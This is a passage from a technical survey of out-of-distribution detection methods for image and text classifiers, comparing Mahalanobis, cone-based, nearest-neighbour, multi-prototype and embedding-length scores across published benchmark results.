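In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to improve near-OOD detection. It subtracts the distance $d_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class:

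$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c d_c^2(z) - d_0^2(z)$$

The subtraction removes what the classes have in common. If the coordinates are first rescaled so that the shared covariance is the identity, any direction in which the class averages do not differ adds the same amount to both distances and cancels. The averages of $C$ classes differ in at most $C - 1$ directions, so with ten classes the relative distance depends on at most nine directions of the embedding. This should help when a new class differs from the known ones in the same features that separate them from each other, and hurt when an input differs in other features. Müller and Hein's results for 44 ImageNet classifiers fit this. The relative distance lowered FPR95, in its usual meaning, from 62.5% to 58.8% on near-OOD sets and raised it slightly, from 29.1% to 30.5%, on far-OOD sets.

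Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal applied the Mahalanobis distance to contrastive embeddings in 2021 with a method called SSD, or SSD+ when labels are available. Müller and Hein write that SSD+ trains the encoder with a contrastive loss, rescales the embeddings to length one, finds cluster centres and applies the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. SSD+ differs from the centroid-angle score on the same encoder mainly in measuring spread.

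Zhou, Liu and Chen (*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, 2021) compared distance and angle as ways to detect OOD text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews, questions or newsgroup posts, and used texts from other tasks as OOD inputs. Their cosine score uses the closest validation example instead of a class centroid. The table gives averages over four ID datasets.

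| Training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 94.1% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary | Cosine | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 98.5% | 7.3% |
| SupCon added | Cosine | 97.7% | 13.0% |
| SupCon added | Mahalanobis | 98.3% | 10.5% |
| Margin loss added | Cosine | 99.0% | 3.8% |
| Margin loss added | Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 1.7% |

Zhou and colleagues designed the margin loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart until the distance between them exceeds the largest distance within a class. Measuring spread helped under all three kinds of training, but most of the improvement came from replacing softmax with the cosine. The OOD texts in these tests all came from other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues instead held out one class of the same dataset, no method they tried reached an AUROC of 80%. The Mahalanobis distance on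 the ordinarily trained model reached 75.5% on questions and 77.2% on newsgroup posts, compared with 73.7% and 76.4% for softmax.

### Cones instead of ellipsoids

All points at a given Mahalanobis distance from a class average form an ellipsoid, which extends equally far in opposite directions. A real cluster may be lopsided. Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the ellipsoid and trace the outline of each class with cones. Their method, HACk-OOD, works as follows:

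1. Average the training embeddings of a class to get its centre, and measure all directions from there. The centroid-angle score measures them from the origin of the space.
2. Draw one cone for each training example of the class, with its tip at the centre and its axis through the example.
3. Open the cone until it reaches the example's $k$-th nearest neighbour in angle, within the same class.
4. Collect the ID embeddings inside the cone and set its provisional length to their mean distance from the centre plus two standard deviations.
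5. Scale all the lengths by a common factor so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

A new input is accepted as in-distribution if it lies inside at least one cone of any class. In the class with spreads of 5 and 20 degrees, cones along the wide direction would be several times longer than cones along the narrow one. Their directions must follow the data. When Vapsi and colleagues pointed the cones in random directions, FPR95 rose by 14 points on CIFAR-100 and by 64 points on CIFAR-10.

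Their main test took encoders trained with SupCon on CIFAR-100 and evaluated them on five OOD sets of textures, scenes and digits. The table gives average FPR95. SHE takes the dot product of an embedding with a stored class average, so it is similar to the centroid-angle score but also depends on vector length. Scale adjusts the network's activations before computing a score from the logits.

| Encoder | SHE | Scale | Mahalanobis | SSD+ | HACk-OOD |
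|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.0% | 55.2% | 55.3% | 54.1% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 57.8% | 56.1% | 50.7% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.9% | 41.8% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 36.1% |

HACk-OOD has the lowest figure on every encoder, and its lead over the best rival grows from about one or two points to nearly six on ResNet-50. Vapsi and colleagues quote a lead of 9.85 points there, but that is over SHE, and Scale did better than SHE. The two ellipsoid methods beat SHE on the smaller encoders but trail it by an average of ten points on ResNet-50, so measuring spread with a covariance matrix can also make detection worse. Their ResNet-50 results also vary widely between OOD sets. SSD+ accepted 5% of the house-number digits in one set but 96% of the scenes in another.

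Some of HACk-OOD's advantage may come from the test procedure. Vapsi and colleagues set the cone lengths using both training and test embeddings, then measured performance on the same ID test images. The method's performance also depends heavily on the encoder. On CIFAR-10 with SupCon training and ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, with an FPR95 of 9.4% against HACk-OOD's 10.6%. With ordinary training on the same data, HACk-OOD's FPR95 was 71.8%, worse than 57.2% for plain softmax and 31.8% for SSD+.

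Near-OOD inputs remained hard to detect. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and ResNet-50, HACk-OOD averaged 76.1% over three near-OOD sets, against 82.4% for the best competing method. On one of these sets, CIFAR-10, HACk-OOD accepted 84.9% of the OOD images, while softmax accepted 81.0%. HACk-OOD also uses more memory than class centroids would, since it keeps a cone for every training example.

### Too few examples per dimension

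A covariance matrix for 2,048-dimensional embeddings has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A detector needs more examples than dimensions to estimate this matrix. Otherwise, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and the matrix has no inverse. ImageNet-1K has roughly 1,200 training images per class, so a detector cannot estimate a separate matrix for each class without some simplification.

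Having somewhat more examples than dimensions isn't enough either. For Gaussian data with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the inverse of the estimated matrix is too large on average by the factor

$$\frac{n}{n - d - 1}$$

The estimate overfits the training sample, so new ID inputs get larger distances than training examples do. With the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 2,048 dimensions, their squared distances are 1.7 times as large on average. A threshold taken from squared distances in the training data would then reject nearly all new ID inputs. This is one reason to set the threshold on a separate calibration set. With all 50,000 CIFAR images and a shared matrix, the factor is only 1.04, and on ImageNet it is negligible. This is the practical reason to share one matrix across classes, even though the classes differ.

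Some detectors work around the shortage. Zhou and colleagues estimated their shared matrix from validation data. For the question dataset, this meant 545 examples in six classes, while RoBERTa's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. They used a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to any direction without variation in the sample. The detector therefore ignored at least 485 of the 1,024 directions, including directions in which no known question ever varied, where a deviation ought to be most suspicious. It still worked well on texts from other tasks.

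Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, reduce the dimensions of a self-supervised contrastive embedding and estimate a separate covariance matrix for each cluster. They argue that small, uniform clusters reduce the estimation error. Uniform clusters do fit a Gaussian better, but small ones leave fewer examples for estimating each matrix. On CIFAR-100, their 50,000 images fell into 109 clusters, about 460 per cluster. They did not measure which effect is larger, and their AUROC of 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against house-number digits does not settle it, since they list SSD at 99.6% on the same task.

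### Near-chance results on ImageNet

The worst results for the Mahalanobis distance come from ImageNet, where a shortage of examples can hardly be the cause, since a shared matrix can be estimated from more than a million images. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it there alongside CTM, its average AUROC was 55.5%, little better than guessing. It reached 85.0% on textures but only about 42% on each of two sets of scenes, which means it ranked scenes as more normal than ID images more often than not. The same score's AUROC was 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and 82.7% on CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

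Müller and Hein found a likely reason why fitted Gaussians can miss unusual inputs by examining the lengths of embeddings. If a class followed a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, its members would all have nearly the same length, because the random contributions of so many coordinates average out. They drew samples from Gaussians fitted to the embeddings of SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, and compared them with the real embeddings. The real embeddings varied much more in length, both between classes and within them. They also had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme deviations than a Gaussian would produce. Extreme examples inflate the estimated variance, which makes moderately strange inputs look ordinary.

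Varying embedding lengths especially distort a shared covariance matrix. Suppose two equally common classes both spread 10 degrees around their centroids, but one has embeddings of length 10 and the other of length 40. Their sideways spreads, measured as distance, are about 1.7 and 6.9, and the shared matrix gives both classes a standard deviation of 5.1. An input of length 10 that lies 25 degrees from the centroid of the class with shorter embeddings is 4.2 units off to the side, or 0.8 shared standard deviations, so it is easily accepted as a member. A genuine member of the other class that lies only 15 degrees from its centroid is 10.4 units off, or 2 standard deviations, so it appears more anomalous than the first input.

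In SwinV2-B, short embeddings got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein then rescaled the OOD embeddings without changing their directions. The detector caught every OOD input when the lengths were doubled and accepted every one when they were halved. It still accepted them all when the embeddings were shrunk to the zero vector, which has no direction. This dependence on length also explains why the score fails on trivial inputs such as plain black images, which often produce short embeddings.

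### What rescaling repaired

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance matrix, and does the same to each new input. In the example, both classes then have a sideways spread of about 0.17. The suspicious input is 2.4 standard deviations out and the genuine class member 1.5, so the suspicious input is correctly ranked as more unusual. Vectors of length one can't follow a Gaussian exactly, since they all lie on a sphere, but the fit improved in practice. On SwinV2-B, the typical gap between a class's variance and the shared variance fell from about 51% to 35%, and the tails came closer to a Gaussian's. False alarms also spread more evenly, over 728 of the thousand ImageNet classes instead of 634.

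Across the 44 classifiers, average FPR95 fell from 62.5% to 52.9% on near-OOD sets and from 29.1% to 23.0% on far-OOD sets. The relative distance improved less, to 53.3% and 29.3%, and lost its advantage on near-OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues' subtraction had probably helped partly by correcting for the effect of length.

Mahalanobis++ and the cosine both ignore length, so comparing them isolates the value of measuring spread. Müller and Hein made this comparison on NINCO, a near-OOD set of photographs whose makers removed all images of ImageNet classes. Each class has one reference vector, and their cosine score is the input's largest cosine to any of these vectors. The table gives FPR95 for five of the classifiers and the average over all 44.

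| Classifier | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained | 38.7% | 34.6% | 27.0% | 18.4% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 48.2% | 58.2% | 45.9% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B16 "augreg", pretrained | 56.8% | 31.3% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon training | 60.6% | 98.3% | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| Average of 44 | 58.9% | 53.8% | 53.1% | 42.9% |

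On average, the plain Mahalanobis distance does no better than the cosine, because measuring spread helps it about as much as variation in embedding length hurts it. When that variation is removed, measuring spread improves detection by ten points, which is strong evidence against the view that the angle is enough for image classifiers in general. The embeddings of the "augreg" transformer, named after its training recipe, already have nearly constant lengths, and there the plain Mahalanobis distance beats the cosine by 22 points without any correction for length.

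Rescaling worsened the average over five OOD sets for three of the 44 classifiers. One was the ordinary ResNet-50, whose far-OOD FPR95 rose from 32.2% to 43.0%, so length can also carry useful information.

The SupCon network gained most from the correction. Its AUROC over the five OOD sets rose from 52.9% to 89.2%. The starting figure was the lowest of the 44 and close to Nguyen and colleagues' result. The SupCon loss ignores vector length, which probably explains why the unscaled distance performs so poorly on this network. Two SupCon encoders for CIFAR-10 also improved, from 59.0% to 96.8% and from 64.2% to 96.8%.

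But this is also one of only two networks in the comparison on which the cosine beat Mahalanobis++, by 58.9% to 59.6%. Once the lengths were equal, measuring spread did not improve detection. We would expect this if SupCon training makes clusters nearly round, but one encoder and one OOD set are weak evidence for that.

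## The view that a class may form several clusters

A covariance matrix can describe a stretched class, but only if the class forms a single cluster around its average, and some classes may not. A "bird" class could contain close-ups of perched birds and distant silhouettes in flight, which look so different that a network embeds them far apart. Suppose half of a class's training embeddings point at 0 degrees and the other half at 80 degrees. The centroid points at 40 degrees, where the class has no members. An OOD input embedded there has a cosine of 1 with the centroid, the best possible score, while every member of the class has a cosine of 0.77. The detector has to allow angles of at least 40 degrees to accept the members, so it also accepts any input embedded between the two groups.

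*MARVEL* lists this single mode per class as a limitation of classifiers based on the von Mises-Fisher distribution. A Gaussian has a similar limitation, since its density peaks at the average of the two groups.

### The length of the average as a warning

The centroid calculation produces a useful check and then throws it away. If all embeddings have length one, the length of their average $m_c$, before rescaling, is

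$$\|m_c\| = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i \in c} \mu_c \cdot z_i$$

This length is the average cosine between the class's members and their centroid. It equals 1 if all members point the same way, and in the example it is $\cos 40°$, or 0.77. Ming and colleagues measured how tightly CIFAR-10 test images gather around their class prototypes. The average cosine was about 0.91 (24.5 degrees) after ordinary training and 0.93 (22.1 degrees) after SupCon training, so a class at 0.77 would be noticeably more spread out.

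However, a class with a short average vector isn't necessarily split. In a space with many dimensions, the average of a single round cluster can be just as short if every member lies 40 degrees from the centroid, each in a different direction. No member lies near the centroid in that case either.

The two cases differ in the angles between pairs of members, although the average cosine over all pairs is $\|m_c\|^2$, or 0.59, in both. In the round cluster, nearly every pair has a cosine close to 0.59, an angle of 54 degrees. In the split class, half the pairs have a cosine near 1 and the other half near 0.17.

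### Nearest-neighbour detection

A detector can avoid the problem by keeping the individual training embeddings. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do this as follows:

1. Run every training example through the network, rescale its embedding to length one and store it.
2. Rescale the embedding of a new input in the same way.
3. Measure its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding, and sort the distances.
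4. Take the $k$-th smallest distance, $r_k$, as the score.
5. Flag the input if $r_k$ exceeds the threshold.

The method needs no class labels once the network is trained. Suppose each group in the split class has hundreds of members, and a typical member's 50th neighbour is 5 degrees away, at a distance of 0.09. The 50th neighbour of the OOD input in the gap is about 40 degrees away, at a distance of 0.68, so the detector easily flags the input.

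The score amounts to an estimate of density. If $k$ of the $n$ stored embeddings lie within $r_k$ of an input, the density there is roughly

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\, b\, r_k^{\,d-1}}$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and the exponent is $d-1$ because the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ dimensions. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ gives the same decisions as the optimal rule based on this estimate if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are sparse. Real OOD inputs lie at small angles to ID data, so they aren't spread evenly, and the proof supports the method only as a general-purpose choice.

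The rescaling in the first two steps is essential. ID embeddings tend to be longer than OOD ones, which can put two ID embeddings far apart even if they point in similar directions. On ImageNet, leaving out the rescaling raised FPR95 by 61 points.

#### Choosing k

With $k = 1$, a single stray training example can make an OOD input look familiar. A large $k$ protects against strays but can make members of small groups look abnormal. If one of the groups in the split class has only 30 members and $k$ is 50, a member's 50th neighbour belongs to the other group, 80 degrees away. The OOD input in the gap is only 40 degrees from its 50th neighbour, so it scores as more normal than the class member.

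Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. An ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images, so if a class consisted of two equal, well-separated groups, the thousandth neighbour of any member would usually lie outside its own group. Yet 1,000 worked best, which suggests that few ImageNet classes were split this badly in this embedding, or that OOD inputs rarely fell into the gaps between groups.

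#### Memory and search time

For ImageNet, the detector stores 2.5 billion numbers, which take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with about 8 megabytes for a thousand centroids. An exact search also needs about 2.5 billion multiplications per input. In Sun and colleagues' tests, processing an image, including running the network, took 10.5 milliseconds with the full search and 7.0 milliseconds with the highest softmax probability as the score.

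Keeping a random 1% of the training embeddings, and reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10 to match, removed the measurable extra time. FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2% on the SupCon encoder. A 1% sample has about 12 images per class, so it can easily miss a small group altogether. The similar results therefore further suggest that small groups mattered little on this benchmark.

#### Results against the Mahalanobis distance

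Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance on the same networks. The table gives average FPR95. SSD+ is the Mahalanobis method used on the SupCon encoders.

| Training and ID data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| SupCon, CIFAR-10 | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet-1K | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| SupCon, ImageNet-1K | 63.2% | 38.5% |

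Nearest neighbours score best in every row, but this doesn't establish that classes form several clusters. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five OOD sets and lost on average because it did very badly on the other two. On ImageNet, part of its deficit probably comes from embedding length, since Müller and Hein later improved it greatly by rescaling the embeddings. Sun and colleagues also ran a standard test of normality, which rejected the hypothesis that each class's embeddings are Gaussian. With many examples per class, such a test can reject normality because of even a small departure, and it would also reject it for a single lopsided cluster.

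### Several prototypes per class

A compromise is to represent each class by a handful of prototypes. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a training method called PALM that gives every class $K$ prototypes $p_{c1}, \dots, p_{cK}$ and models it as a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions:

$$p(z \mid c) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, p_{cj} \cdot z}$$

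The weights $w_j$ set how much each prototype contributes to the density. With equally weighted prototypes at 0 and 80 degrees and a concentration of 10, the density at either prototype is about five times the density halfway between them. A single centroid at 40 degrees would put the highest density at that halfway point.

PALM has six prototypes per class by default, a number that Lu and colleagues set by hand. Training starts from random prototypes and repeats these steps for each batch of images:

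1. Compute how similar each image's embedding is to the six prototypes of its class.
2. Turn the similarities into weights, adjusted so that each prototype receives an equal share of the class's images in the batch. Without this adjustment, one prototype could attract them all.
3. For each image, set the smallest of the six weights to zero.
4. Move each prototype slightly towards the weighted average of its images, and rescale it to length one.
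5. Update the network so that embeddings move closer to their own prototypes and away from those of other classes. A second term in the loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

The pruning in step 3 removes an image's weakest link to a prototype but not the prototype itself, so a simple class keeps six prototypes even if fewer would be enough.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and nearest-neighbour distance as the score, PALM had an average FPR95 of 30.2%, compared with 40.9% for CIDER, Ming and colleagues' method with one prototype per class. Lu and colleagues also trained PALM with different numbers of prototypes and got worse results with only one per class. This second comparison is more direct evidence for using several prototypes, because PALM and CIDER differ in other ways too.

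But PALM uses its prototypes only during training. To score a new input, Lu and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on embeddings from before the projection head, while the prototypes lie in the space after it. Their results therefore support training an encoder with several prototypes per class, but don't show that a detector has to compare inputs with them.

#### Setting the number before training

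Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that using a fixed number of prototypes per class wastes prototypes on simple classes. When they reproduced PALM on CIFAR-100, 55 of its 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class (cosine above 0.99). The overlaps were mostly between similar classes, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip.

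Their method, APEX, chooses the number for each class before training. It runs the training images through DINOv2, fits mixtures of $K$ Gaussians to each class for various values of $K$, and picks the $K$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC}(K) = N_K \ln n_c - 2 \ln \hat L_K$$

$N_K$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, $n_c$ the number of images in the class and $\hat L_K$ the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Another Gaussian always improves the fit, but the first term penalizes the parameters it adds. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, so another Gaussian must raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.1 per added parameter. In 100 dimensions, with one variance per dimension, it adds 201 parameters and must raise the log-likelihood by about 625. APEX then trains much as PALM does and does not add or remove prototypes during training. One weakness is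 that the groups DINOv2 separates may not be separate in the network that APEX trains.

Choosing the number of prototypes per class this way lowered FPR95 from 33.4%, for the reproduced PALM, to 30.1%. A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation. When Peng and colleagues shuffled the same numbers among the classes, FPR95 was 30.8%. Most of the gain remained even when classes had the wrong number of prototypes, and the 0.7-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. APEX also removed all collisions by the 0.99 criterion, but its closest pair of prototypes from different classes was only about 9 degrees apart.

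APEX's final score goes back to one average per class. It divides the squared Mahalanobis distance by a factor that grows with the quality of the class's prototypes, which lowered FPR95 further to 29.3%. This beats the reproduced PALM result but not the 28.0% that Lu and colleagues originally reported for PALM. CIDER's results vary between papers by a similar amount, from 40.9% to 47.0%, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

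#### Adding and removing prototypes during training

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, change the number while the network trains. Their method, PID, first splits any prototype whose images vary more than twice as much as is typical for the class. It later deletes prototypes that lie too close to another class, using the ratio

$$B = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of the same class}}$$

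where distance means one minus the cosine. PID deletes a prototype if $B$ is below 2.5. On CIFAR-100, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168. If every class kept at least one prototype, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended up with exactly one.

PID's average FPR95 was 25.3%, lower than that of PALM or APEX, but this result is sensitive to the splitting threshold. Changing the threshold from 2.0 to 1.9 raised FPR95 to 36.7%, and changing it to 2.1 raised FPR95 to 38.6%. The extra prototypes also didn't help with the most similar OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, PID accepted 90.0% of the images, compared with 88.1% for plain softmax.

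PID's deletion rule could not preserve the split class in the opening example. Two prototypes 80 degrees apart are at a distance of 0.83, so the nearest prototype of another class would have to be at least 2.07 away, but the largest possible distance is 2. PALM and APEX also discourage wide splits, because their losses pull prototypes of the same class together. All three methods are better suited to describing variation within a compact class than to representing a class split into distant pieces.

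### Different scores on the same encoders

Comparing whole methods mixes the effect of the encoder with that of the score. Ming and colleagues therefore tested both distances on two encoders, SupCon and CIDER, with the same architecture and CIFAR-100 as ID data. CIDER's training also pushes the class prototypes apart. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD sets, with $k = 300$.

| Encoder | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
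|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| CIDER | 44.4% | 46.9% |

Nearest neighbours work better on SupCon embeddings, and the Mahalanobis distance works better on CIDER embeddings. The encoder matters more than the score. Changing the encoder lowers FPR95 by 13 to 23 points, while changing the score moves it by 2.5 to 7 points.

The advantage of nearest neighbours on SupCon also depends heavily on one OOD set, LSUN scenes, where they accept 49.0% of inputs and the Mahalanobis distance accepts 79.4%. Without LSUN, the two methods accept 63.0% and 64.1% on average. If SupCon classes commonly split into groups, we would expect nearest neighbours to have a broader lead.

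PALM follows the same pattern as CIDER. On its encoder, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 28.0%, compared with 30.2% for nearest neighbours. Even though the encoder was trained with six prototypes per class, a score that fits one Gaussian to each class did slightly better than one that makes no assumption about clusters. These comparisons don't include the centroid-angle score, which also ignores spread.

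### The defence of a single centroid

Wang and Xiao tested what happens when a detector moves step by step from individual training examples to one centroid. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, 5,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and 1,763 OOD images from a general photograph collection. At the start, five randomly sampled training embeddings, or anchors, represent each class. Leaving out optional weights, the score for a class with anchors $a_{c1}, \dots, a_{c5}$ is

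$$A_c(z) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \phi\!\left(\frac{\|z - a_{cj}\|}{\sigma_c}\right)$$

The bell-shaped function $\phi$ falls as the distance grows, and the scale $\sigma_c$ sets how quickly. The detector uses the largest $A_c(z)$ over all classes. The table shows AUROC after each change, averaged over three random samples of training images. Softmax alone had an AUROC of 84.8%.

| Score | AUROC |
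|---|---|
| Five anchors, separate scale for each class | 73.2% |
| Five anchors, one scale for all classes | 87.1% |
| Centroid of the five anchors | 90.2% |
| Cosine to that centroid | 90.2% |
| Cosine to the centroid of 12 images | 91.2% |

The largest gain, 13.9 points, came from giving all classes one scale, which seems to contradict the case for measuring each class's spread. The likely explanation is that the score doesn't correct for differences in scale. With a Gaussian $\phi$, an input at a distance of 0.8 from an anchor contributes 0.14 if the scale is 0.4 and 0.61 if it is 0.8. A proper density would lower the peak of the wider curve to compensate, as $Z_d(\kappa)$ does in the von Mises-Fisher distribution. Without this correction, a class with a large scale can make almost any input look in-distribution.

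Replacing the anchors with their centroid added another 3.2 points. If classes had commonly consisted of distant groups, the centroids would have fallen between them and AUROC should have dropped. Averaging helps a round cluster because each anchor deviates from the true centroid in a different direction, so the deviations partly cancel. Members of the round cluster described earlier have a cosine of 0.77 with the true centroid, 0.27 higher than an OOD input with a cosine of 0.5. This difference shrinks to about 0.20 on average when measured against a single anchor, but only to 0.25 against the centroid of five anchors. The further gain from using 12 images fits this explanation.

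Wang and Xiao call the improvement from centroids an empirical result because their theory doesn't predict it. They do not claim that centroids improve AUROC in general. They prove an upper limit on how much a class's score can change when its centroid replaces its anchors, and the limit is small if the anchors lie close together. On ImageNet, this limit was too loose to guarantee the order of any pair of inputs. Switching from distance to cosine left the ranking unchanged, as their theory requires.

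Five random anchors are also a weak baseline. Nearest-neighbour distance over the whole training set is a fairer one, and it did worse than Nguyen and colleagues' centroids on ImageNet-1K. On the six OpenOOD tasks where Wang and Xiao ran both methods, their scores never differed by more than 1.6 AUROC points, and each method was ahead on three. These results come from ordinary classifiers and are averaged over ten to a thousand classes, so a few badly split classes could easily go unnoticed. An operator can look for such classes by checking the length of each class's average embedding before relying on its centroid.

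## The view that length and the choice of origin matter

Embeddings of length 2 and length 20 get the same centroid-angle score if they point the same way. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) describes this as an implicit assumption that length carries no information relevant to the task. The score also depends on the origin, the point from which directions are measured. By default, the origin is where all coordinates are zero, although nothing in the data makes this point special. Some researchers would keep the length, some would move the origin, and some would do both.

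### Why contrastive training lengthens familiar embeddings

Although the contrastive loss ignores vector length, training changes the length anyway. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, explain why. For two views at an angle $\phi$, the gradient of their cosine with respect to $z_i$ is perpendicular to $z_i$ and has size $\sin\phi / \|z_i\|$. A training step with learning rate $\gamma$ therefore adds a perpendicular piece, and by Pythagoras's theorem

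$$\|z_i'\|^2 = \|z_i\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 \sin^2\phi}{\|z_i\|^2}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, an embedding of length 1 that lies 30 degrees from its partner grows to 1.12 in one step, and no such step can shorten it. In a real network, a step changes shared weights instead of a single vector, so an update for one cat image probably lengthens the embeddings of similar cat images too. Inputs that resemble many training examples should therefore end up with the longest embeddings.

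Draganov and colleagues found that, in networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10, embeddings of new CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter than those of training images, and embeddings of CIFAR-100 images were much shorter. The pattern also held when the two datasets were swapped. In a simulation with classes of unequal frequency, the more frequent classes got longer embeddings, so a detector that uses length may flag ordinary members of rare classes as out-of-distribution.

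Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, suspect another cause, which is that the network can lower its loss by lengthening the embeddings of training images without making their views any more alike. Suppose two views of an image lie one unit apart, each at distance 1 from the origin, so the angle between them is 60 degrees. If both move out to distance 5 and stay one unit apart, the angle falls to 11.5 degrees, which lowers the loss.

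Classifiers trained on cosines show the same effect. Shalev and colleagues found in 2018 that their networks produced shorter vectors for misclassified inputs as well as for OOD ones. *von Mises-Fisher Loss* (2021) reports that length separates correct from incorrect predictions better after training on cosines than after ordinary training, even though only the ordinary loss depends on length.

### Scores that combine length with similarity

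CSI stands for "contrasting shifted instances". The method adds rotated copies of each image to self-supervised contrastive training and treats them as negatives. Its basic score multiplies the cosine to the nearest training example $x_m$ by the length of the new input's vector, taken after the projection head:

$$S(x) = \|z(x)\| \max_m \cos\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big)$$

When the score is cosine times length, an input with a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 10 scores 8, while one with a cosine of 0.9 and a length of 6 scores 5.4. Tack and colleagues tested cosine and length separately. They trained on one class at a time and treated the dataset's other classes as OOD. The table gives the average AUROC.

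| Dataset | Cosine only | Length only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 83.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Length alone beat the cosine alone on every dataset, and adding the cosine to length gained about one point or less. However, self-supervised training pushes images of the same class apart, which may weaken the cosine. When Tack and colleagues trained with labels, they used softmax probability as the score, so their experiments don't show whether length helps a SupCon encoder.

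Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, use labels but no contrastive loss. They replace each logit with the cosine between the embedding and the class's weight vector, divided by a temperature. Their score is the length of the embedding divided by a Mahalanobis term:

$$S(x) = \frac{\|z\|}{\prod_b \min_c d_{c,b}^2(x)}$$

Here $d_{c,b}$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ at block $b$ of the network. At the last block, the method rescales the embedding to length one before measuring the distance, so there its original length affects the result only through the numerator.

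Their theoretical case for length is weak. They write both the cosine and the class probability as fractions, then infer that because the fractions are proportional, the denominators, length and the probability of being in-distribution, are proportional too. But equal fractions can have different denominators, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. Their experiments are more persuasive. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house-number digits as OOD data, the lengths of the two sets overlapped heavily after ordinary training and very little after training on cosines. When they blended the two kinds of images, average length fell as the share of digits rose.

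The full score averaged an AUROC of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures overstate its performance, because several of the OOD sets contained the kind of resized images in which Tack and colleagues had found artefacts from faulty resizing. On ImageNet-30, with eight OOD sets of ordinary photographs and textures, Noh and colleagues reported an average of 92.5%, compared with 93.6% for the labelled version of CSI.

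### Long embeddings from unfamiliar inputs

In ordinary softmax training, once the network classifies a training example correctly, a longer embedding raises the probability of the right class, so training rewards strong responses to class features. Unfamiliar inputs that share those features can therefore have long embeddings too, which is why Nguyen and colleagues left length out of CTM. Müller and Hein found that the near-OOD photographs in NINCO tend to have longer embeddings than ImageNet images. They suggest that detectors based on length may need special training schemes.

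The choice of layer also matters. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that ordinary training forces the last embedding to be long, and that images people can't recognize may still activate a network's filters. Its method picks the block where ID images produce the largest responses relative to artificial OOD images made from them.

Another option is to train the network so that length has a known distribution. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) tests whether the length of a 256-dimensional embedding is a plausible draw from a chi distribution with 256 degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, about 5% of ID embeddings are shorter than 14.8, so a detector can set its threshold without a calibration set. This works only if the lengths of new ID embeddings follow that distribution.

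### GEODE and the gap in length at the class boundary

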